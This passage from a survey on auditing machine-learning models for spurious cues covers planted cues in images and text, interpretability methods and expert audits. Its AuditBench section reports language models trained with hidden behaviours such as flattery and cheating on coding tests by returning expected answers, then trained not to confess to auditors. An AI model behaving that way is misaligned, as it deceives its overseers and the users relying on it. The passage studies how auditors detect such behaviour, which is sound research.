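*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that runs such tests on behavior in ordinary conversations. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although it could return numbers higher than "max". After an agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses. The explanation that the names had misled the model thus correctly predicted the effect of renaming them.

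The researchers then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change the models' own behavior. The predictions improved on new cases and on questions with planted hints, a type of question not used in the training. However, a different model trained on the same data predicted the behavior equally well, so there was no sign that the models had private access to their own workings. In contrast, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models on average predicted their own behavior somewhat better than other models predicted it, in tasks such as naming a particular word of an answer before writing it.

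Free-form explanations were harder to improve than yes-or-no predictions. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behavior in their own words, then had other models use the explanations to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they often contained confident, specific and wrong claims about what an edit would do.

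## How reliably the methods find planted cues

When an attribution map of an ordinary X-ray network highlights the patient's shoulder, the network may rely on the shoulder or the map may be misleading, and researchers have no known answer to check it against. A map without odd highlights is just as hard to score. Researchers therefore plant a cue in the training data, so that they know what a method should find. They also have to check that the model learned to use the cue, since a method is right not to report a cue the model ignores. Finally, they need similar models that ignore the cue, because otherwise a method that reports the cue in every model would get a perfect score.

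### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation in this way: attribution maps, TCAV and influence functions. The cues they planted were the hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They used hand radiographs, knee radiographs graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They called a model spurious if its spurious score showed that it relied on a planted cue, and normal if its scores showed that it relied on none of them.

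To compare attribution maps, they used a standard measure of how similar two images look, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On the paper's scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and more than 0.75 is high. The main comparisons were:

- **Known cue:** the spurious model's map of an image with the cue, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. This should be high.
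- **False alarm:** the normal model's map of an image with the cue, compared with the same ideal map. This should be low.
- **Unknown cue:** the two models' maps of the same image without the cue. If these are very similar, an auditor who has only such images is unlikely to notice a problem.

The results for bone age were:

| Method | Tag, known cue | Tag, false alarm | Tag, unknown cue | Blur, known cue |
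|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. All four methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but also, to some extent, when the model ignored it. The false-alarm score was above 0.4 in all three tasks. For dog breeds, the plain gradient scored 0.76 on false alarms and 0.71 on the known cue, so its maps highlighted the tag slightly more clearly in models that did not use it than in models that did. Guided backpropagation was the best method for the known cue but the worst for false alarms. None of the methods showed the blur well, with known-cue scores between 0.13 and 0.35 across the tasks.

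TCAV gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers supplied example images of each cue, it detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, the scores of spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. The researchers also examined a method that uses image segments as concepts, so nobody has to name the cue. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

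The training images that influence functions ranked highest for a tagged test image had the tag more often when the model was spurious. But they also belonged to the test image's class more often, which can look like a sign of a sound model. To find the cue, an auditor would have to choose a tagged test image and notice what the top-ranked images share.

### When nobody knows the cue

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods are ineffective when the auditor does not know the cue, but for attribution maps, the similarity scores alone do not establish this. Across the three tasks, the unknown-cue score for the tag was 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation. Those scores indicate weak similarity on the paper's scale, or very close to it, so the two models' maps of untagged images looked quite different. Only guided backpropagation, which scored 0.64 to 0.75, produced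 maps similar enough to support the conclusion.

But the low scores do not show that the maps would reveal the tag either. Two normal models trained from different random starts can also produce different maps, and the paper does not report how similar those maps are. If their similarity were also about 0.37, the difference would have nothing to do with the tag. The scores for the blur also give reason for doubt, because they were mostly even lower than those for the tag, although the maps barely showed the blur on images that had it. Someone who audits a single model also has no normal version to compare it with.

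The paper's user study is better evidence. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine learning model before. They rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). One group knew that the model might use spurious signals, and the other did not. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
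|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who knew about the possible signals and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. Calling the explanations "ineffective" in the other groups is slightly too strong, because they may have made uninformed participants more cautious. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model 3 and the normal one 4, though a one-point difference is weak evidence. Informed participants who saw no explanation rated the spurious model higher than the normal one.

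### A classifier that reads the explanations

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) challenged both the measures and the conclusion. It compared ideal maps, constructed for a toy task with a planted stripe, with maps of pure noise. On the known-cue measure, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965. On the unknown-cue measure, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996. Similarity scores therefore mean little without a baseline for the same images.

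Their alternative is to train a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model behind it is spurious. For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on pictures of simple shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and they tested it on the remaining 30 of each. In theory, its lowest possible average loss, in bits, is

$$1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{spurious}}, P_{\text{normal}}),$$

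where the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 if both kinds of model produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Real classifiers rarely reach this limit, so the score is simply the classifier's accuracy, with 50% as chance.

The classifier was right 99% to 100% of the time on three-dimensional shapes and 72% to 83% of the time on flat ones when it used integrated-gradients maps. Its accuracy was 68% to 89% with influential training examples and 57% to 74% with concept-based explanations. For three-dimensional shapes, it could identify the spurious models from the maps even when the images lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it, where a person would see nothing unusual.

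Cardozo and colleagues show that the explanations contain information that people miss, but not how a person could use it to name the cue. Each classifier had learned from 140 labeled models, half of which used the cue in question, and an auditor looking for an unknown cue has no such collection. The classifier may also have recognized a side effect of training on the cue instead of the cue itself. With ideal maps, its accuracy on images from unrelated classes without the cue was no better than chance, because such maps contain no trace of the cue there.

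### Nonsense words in text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) developed a similar test for text. They inserted invented words, absent from the original data, into extra training examples and labelled these examples by the invented words alone. In the simplest version, one word determines the label. In another, the order of two words determines it. A blog post of the same title (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) gives the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes first. Neither word is enough by itself, so with only "zeroa" the sentence keeps its original positive label.

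The researchers made sure that their models used the planted words. On new texts with these words, the models were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts could have revealed the label.

They then ranked the words of each text by attribution score. If $k$ words determine the label, *precision* is the share of those words that rank in the top $k$. The table shows precision on short film reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word.

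| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM, and vice versa. For the LSTM, all four methods reliably found a planted cue that was a single word, but they did worse when the cue was a pair of words. A precision near 0.5 on a pair usually means that one of the two words is missing from the top of the ranking, and someone who sees only the other word would misunderstand the rule.

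Small technical choices also affected precision. The gradient for a word is a list of numbers, which the method must turn into one score. For BERT, using the list's Euclidean length gave a precision of at least 0.87 in every test, while using its average gave at most 0.46. Averaging lets positive and negative numbers cancel, so the list $(3, -3)$ has an average of 0 even though its length is about 4.2.

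These results are more encouraging than those for images, but the test is easier in some ways. It does not count false alarms, because every test example contains words that the model uses. A reader would also notice "zeroa" at the top of a ranking much sooner than an ordinary word such as "seven".

### Hidden behaviors in language models

Researchers can plant whole patterns of behavior in language models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some of these behaviors depend on a cue in the input. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, and treats everyone else normally. Others are general habits such as flattery, so the benchmark covers more than spurious cues.

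The researchers planted each behavior by training on either conversations that show it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, for a total of 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool has another language model write many text openings, which the examined model continues as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or change activations, such as sparse autoencoders, helped with some models but made results slightly worse on the models that had received the stronger training against confessing.

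The agent's success depended as much on the type of model as on the tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. On the hardest type, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2%. On that type, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary conversation.

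A run can fail even when the tool finds relevant evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general coding questions and missed the behavior. In other cases, agents hardly used a helpful tool, or they followed misleading evidence from a noisy one.

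A tool may also do badly because of its implementation. In the original benchmark, steering a model's activations toward honesty made the agent less successful. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tried a different version of steering on the models trained on documents. The agent succeeded 83% to 91% of the time with this version, compared with 35% to 39% with the original version and 42% to 44% without steering.

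Some of the planted behaviors may be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, with the ordinary Qwen3-14B, which has no planted behavior, as the control. A model passed if it showed its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the control did. Only 7 passed. An auditing tool's failure to find a behavior that a model rarely shows is weak evidence against the tool.

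### The same behavior, planted in different ways

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way a behavior is planted affects how easily tools find it, even when the behavior is equally strong. (A *model organism* is a model trained to have a behavior researchers want to study.) The team planted three harmless behaviors, such as recommending Italian food whenever food comes up, in two small language models. They adjusted the training so that nearly all models with the same behavior showed it about equally often.

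The tools' success still varied widely, and the training method that made a behavior easiest to find often did not do so for another behavior or base model. The clearest difference was between directly trained models and *distilled* ones, which learn from the answers of a model that already has the behavior. An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to the behavior being correctly identified in 41.1% of cases for directly trained models and 16.3% for distilled ones.

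One possible explanation is that the original training texts have an unnatural style that leaves traces in the activations. A distilled model is trained only on ordinary-looking answers, not on those texts. Mixing unrelated data into the training, which should also dilute such traces, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the behavior harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in larger models.

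Planting a behavior can also damage the model in ways that affect the test. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained a medical question-answering model to use three demographic shortcuts: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing low doses for Asian patients. They made many versions of each and had an agent audit the 163 that had learned the shortcut well enough. The agent found the race shortcut most easily and the age shortcut least easily.

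The apparent effect of the damage depended on the shortcut. Models with the race shortcut showed more evidence of it in their activations if they had kept more of their medical accuracy, whereas models with the gender shortcut showed less if they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they make it hard to correct a benchmark score for the damage. Wang and colleagues recommend undoing part of the weight changes after training. In one model with the age shortcut, keeping 80% of the change brought the model closer to its original state and left the shortcut at about full strength.

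### What planted cues leave out

Planted cues are usually stronger than natural ones. The 2022 image study compared models scoring above 0.85 with models scoring below 0.1, which leaves out models that use a cue some of the time. The cues the audio pipeline found were as regular as laughter in every recording of applause. Researchers can make such tests more realistic by varying the cue's strength. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) does this with pictures of clothing in ten classes, where a colored patch, background or tint matches the class 50%, 80% or 95% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

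Natural cues also come in mixtures. Suppose a two-class model responds to ten weak cues, each of which adds 0.4 to the log-odds of a class. If the model gives an input a 10% probability of belonging to that class, adding one cue raises the probability to 14%. The predicted class stays the same, so each cue has a spurious score of 0 on such inputs. Adding all ten raises the probability to 86%. A benchmark with one dominant cue per model cannot show whether a method would detect this combined effect, and even SAIA's benchmark has at most two attributes per model.

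Success on planted behaviors may not carry over to behaviors that arise naturally. The best evidence comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who gave a language model a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it whether the edit would change a certain naturally arising behavior. Access to activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in words did not improve the model's predictions, although the same kinds of tools had helped in tests with planted behaviors.

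Their explanation is that a behavior planted by narrow training often shows up in the activations as a topic that does not belong in the conversation. A natural cue is already in the prompt, so it does not stand out in the activations. The tools usually detected both the cue and the behavior, but almost never the link between them. Only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior had a description in words that explicitly identified the cue as the cause.

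One could object that auditors need these tools to find possible causes, not to test causes already proposed. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which researchers had used a tool to find the cause of a strange behavior, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behavior alone. Four cases are too few to show whether auditors need the tools for this. The main experiment also used the tools only to read activations, not to change them, and covered only behaviors that a clear edit to the prompt could explain.

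Finally, even a benchmark has no labels for cues that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the habits their models had before training, so an agent could report a real problem and still fail the test. Similarly, Delzer and Bender found an unplanted black bar in tissue images. It may have been a real shortcut, but it is scored as a mistake if only the planted cue counts as correct.

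## Judging whether a detected criterion is sound

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher, so a hospital that used the rule to send them home would have put them in danger.

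Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected it, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women might also receive more intensive care, so a network could have learned to send them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which had the same problem with asthma but let them see the weight on asthma and change it.

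An editing test that switched asthma from "no" to "yes" would have shown that the model used asthma, but not that the rule was dangerous. The danger depended on how hospitals treated patients with asthma and what they would do with the predictions.

### Reading the criteria of an additive model

Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a *generalized additive model*, which adds up separate contributions to the log-odds of death:

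$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

People can view each $f_j$ as a curve for one feature, such as age. The feature raises the predicted risk where the curve is above zero. The last sum covers ten pairs of features, which people can view as heat maps. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests, which are much harder to interpret.

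The graph for asthma showed a lower predicted risk for patients with asthma. A doctor who sees this can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall.

The graphs also showed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, probably because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no values in that range. The people who recorded the data had apparently entered normal heart rates as 0.

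A curve can be easy to read and still be misleading. Caruana and colleagues warn that the model relies on correlations, and that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the other curves. Wheezing is among the 46 features, so the model might attribute part of the asthma effect to it. The approach also requires features that are individually meaningful, which pixels are not.

### Causes, stability and expert reasons

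People commonly judge a criterion by whether it is causally linked to the outcome, whether it holds in other settings, or whether an expert can justify it. In the asthma case, the results of these tests depend on what the model is for.

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia die under usual care, but 20% would die if sent home. Writing $do$ for an action someone takes, as opposed to a fact someone observes, the two numbers are

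$$\Pr[\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}] = 0.05, \qquad \Pr[\text{death} \mid \text{asthma},\, do(\text{home})] = 0.20.$$

An insurer estimating how many patients will die needs the first number, and a doctor deciding whom to admit needs the second. In the slides for his talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) therefore called the original model correct for actuarial use but in need of repair before being used for treatment decisions.

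The rule that asthma predicts a lower risk of death passes the stability test at any hospital that gives asthma patients intensive care, but fails once a hospital acts on it. An expert can fully explain the pattern but would not accept it as a reason to send someone home. The causal test is ambiguous, because asthma does lower the death rate by getting patients into intensive care. Treatment decisions require a narrower causal test of what happens to these patients if someone acts on the prediction.

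A causal test can be too strict when the only goal is prediction, as in the earlier example of predicting tides from the brightness of the night. But a test of stability can be too lenient, as the earlier example of the toxic comment filter shows.

### A true association that answers the wrong question

Tumors contain many genetic changes, or variants. A few, called drivers, help the cancer grow, and the rest are called passengers. Raimondi, Passemiers and colleagues (2021), in *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes*, tested programs designed to tell the two apart. In the usual datasets, the drivers are concentrated in a small number of known cancer genes, while the passengers are spread over thousands of genes. A program can therefore do well by recognizing the gene and ignoring the variant.

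To show how far this goes, Raimondi and colleagues built a "dummy" predictor that calls a variant a driver if its gene contains at least one known driver in the dataset. It had an AUC of 98.1%, higher than any real program. They then kept only genes with both kinds of variant, which left 4,093 variants in 153 genes:

| Predictor | Usual data | Genes with both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | 98.1% | 50.0% |
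| CHASMplus | 94.3% | 72.3% |
| CHASM 3.1 | 91.1% | 76.6% |
| ParsSNP | 86.9% | 59.4% |

The dummy has an unfair advantage because it looks up the labels of the test data, so its first score is best read as an upper limit on what gene identity could contribute. The real programs' losses may also come partly from the second dataset being harder, since five programs that do not specialize in cancer lost 7 to 12 percentage points. Most of the cancer programs lost considerably more, up to 27.5 points.

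This criterion does well on all three tests. Cancer genes are causally involved in cancer, the association should hold in other hospitals, and any biologist would accept the criterion as relevant. But a doctor cannot use it to determine which of several variants in the same cancer gene matters. Comparing cases that share the criterion exposes this problem, much as scoring the pneumonia network separately at each hospital did.

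### Predictive features that people cannot see

A criterion that no expert recognizes may still be valid. Adversarial examples are images with changes that are too small for people to notice but make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these changes alter patterns that do predict the class.

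For two classes labeled $y = \pm 1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if a small change $\delta$ to the image can reverse the correlation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_\delta\, y f(x+\delta)\big] < 0.$$

For example, if $f(x) = y$ on every image and an invisible change can shift $f$ by 1.5, the second expression is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$.

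To test whether such features are enough to learn from, Ilyas and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 photographs imperceptibly so that a network assigned them to another class, then labeled them with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained new networks on these photographs and tested them on unaltered ones with correct labels. When the new class was chosen at random, the networks were right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing.

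When Ilyas and colleagues assigned each class a fixed wrong label, accuracy was 43.7%. The visible features consistently pointed to the wrong class, so the networks must have learned from something else. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that for a classifier, ears or a tail are no more natural than any other equally predictive feature. On this view, the less visible features are objectionable only because of a human preference.

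One reply is that not every adversarial example uses a predictive feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that do from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that other causes were possible. Another reply is that the features may be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns entangled with meaningful ones from dataset artifacts that are independent of the meaningful patterns.

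The experiment also cannot show that the invisible features are sound, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, and even the hospital tag would predict well on test images from the same collection as its training images.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner draws a similar distinction in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). He objects that researchers recognize only signal and noise, when a useful pattern can also be an *artifact*. A lens flare, for example, shows where the light source is, but its shape comes partly from the lens. A pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artifact, since some birds see colors in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Whether a pattern counts as an artifact also depends on purpose, because a director may add lens flares deliberately.

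Buckner proposes finding out how a feature arises, checking whether different methods find it, and testing whether intervening on it has the expected effects. For an unfamiliar bone texture that predicts age, one could check whether it still appears with a different scanner, whether differently designed networks use it, and whether it changes in children whose treatment speeds up bone growth. The second check is weak by itself because networks trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut. Buckner also considers whether requiring a successful intervention is too strict, since some sciences rely on patterns that hold across many situations but that scientists cannot manipulate.

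### What removing a cue can cost

Removing a cue can make a model worse even when everyone agrees that the cue is spurious. Khani and Liang (2020) show this with a tiny linear model in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. The true rule is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, and the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$.

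Without $s$, the smallest weights that fit the training data give the prediction $2z_1$, which ignores $z_2$. With $s$, they give $z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$. If $\alpha$ is 2, the model with the spurious feature is exactly right. If $\alpha$ is −2, its error on $z_2$ is twice that of the model without it. Whether removing $s$ helps therefore depends on parts of the input that the training data did not cover, and on how common they are in each group.

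Khani and Liang also trained networks to detect lipstick in photographs of celebrities, with and without a recorded attribute for earrings as an extra input:

| Person wears | Share of photographs | With attribute | Without | Without, self-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
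| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| **All** | **100%** | **83.5%** | **82.5%** | **83.2%** |

Removing the attribute lowered average accuracy by one percentage point and accuracy for people wearing both by almost 11 points, but it raised accuracy in the worst group by nearly 26 points. People who care most about the worst group would probably accept this trade. The networks had only 1,000 labeled photographs, and in a similar experiment with digits the gap shrank as the training data grew.

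The last column shows a partial remedy. A new network without the attribute learns from 50,000 further photographs labeled by the network with the attribute. This recovers most of the lost average accuracy.

Measured accuracy can drop without the model getting worse, because a correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong. In a toxic-comment dataset, hiding identity terms lowered accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" by 40 points and raised it on non-toxic ones by 19. Khani and Liang found biased labels in this dataset, such as a "toxic" label on a comment that merely said a user was gay, so part of the 40-point drop may not be a real loss.

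### Dermatologists as auditors

When there is no agreement on whether a cue is legitimate, one option is to ask experts. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues did this in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023) for five classifiers that detect melanoma, including two smartphone apps. For each photograph of a skin lesion, a generative model made one version that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. Two dermatologists examined hundreds of these pairs for each classifier without knowing how it had labelled them. They said which version looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

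All five classifiers relied on how dark the lesion was, and usually treated darker lesions as more suspicious, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. It had not been trained on such images. On them, it treated darker lesions as more likely to be benign, and agreed with the dermatologists less than chance would predict. The app Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most, but other classifiers performed better, so agreement with experts was not the same as accuracy.

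Several criteria were hard to judge. Brown spots on the surrounding skin can indicate age or sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, but no established diagnostic guideline uses them. Hair and skin texture may reveal where on the body the lesion is. A plausible reason for using a cue does not show that a classifier uses it correctly. For example, brown spots made some classifiers more likely to predict melanoma and others less likely, and sun exposure cannot justify both.

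DeGrave and colleagues considered a dependence on lighting or color balance almost certainly undesirable. They confirmed the dependence by shifting the colors of 20,260 images. A pinker tint moved one classifier's predictions toward benign and Scanoma's toward malignant.

The audit also showed that a wrong answer can come from a sound criterion. Scanoma misclassified a benign lesion as malignant partly because of the lesion's irregular pigment pattern, and the dermatologists among the researchers would have ordered a biopsy for the same reason. The audit's main limitation is that experts can report only differences they notice and can describe, so it may miss patterns that only the classifiers use.

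In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025), ophthalmologists and AI researchers assessed altered retinal images and found them realistic. The method adds signs of disease to a healthy retina while preserving features such as the blood vessels. Realistic images make an expert audit easier, but realism alone does not show that the classifier's criteria are sound.

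### A reward model with readable weights

Reward models usually produce a single score without showing the reasons for it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that resembles the additive pneumonia model. They turned Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of principles for its models, into a rubric of 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A language model scores each answer on the items, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. In their experiments, they used 89 items and fitted the initial weights to a language model's rankings of answers.

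When Gemma 3 12B supplied the rankings, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it. In an ordinary reward model, someone would have had to suspect this and test for it. Here the researchers could read the weight and replace it with a penalty. In models trained with the penalty, ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, including for kinds of text not used in training.

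The rubric can also keep out a bias that its items cannot express. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favor job recommendations that match gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the models trained with them, while rubric-based ones passed on little of it. Their rubric has an item for treating people differently by gender, but none that records which gender benefits.

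The same restriction limits what an auditor can see. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that any behavior missing from the rubric is outside direct control, and that training pressure may shift toward it. For the listed items, an auditor can read the weights but can't see how the language model arrives at the scores. If it gives longer answers higher scores for helpfulness, the reward favors length even though length has no weight of its own. The experiments also trained only on the best answers selected from a fixed set, so it is unclear how well the rubric would work if a model could keep searching for answers that score well.
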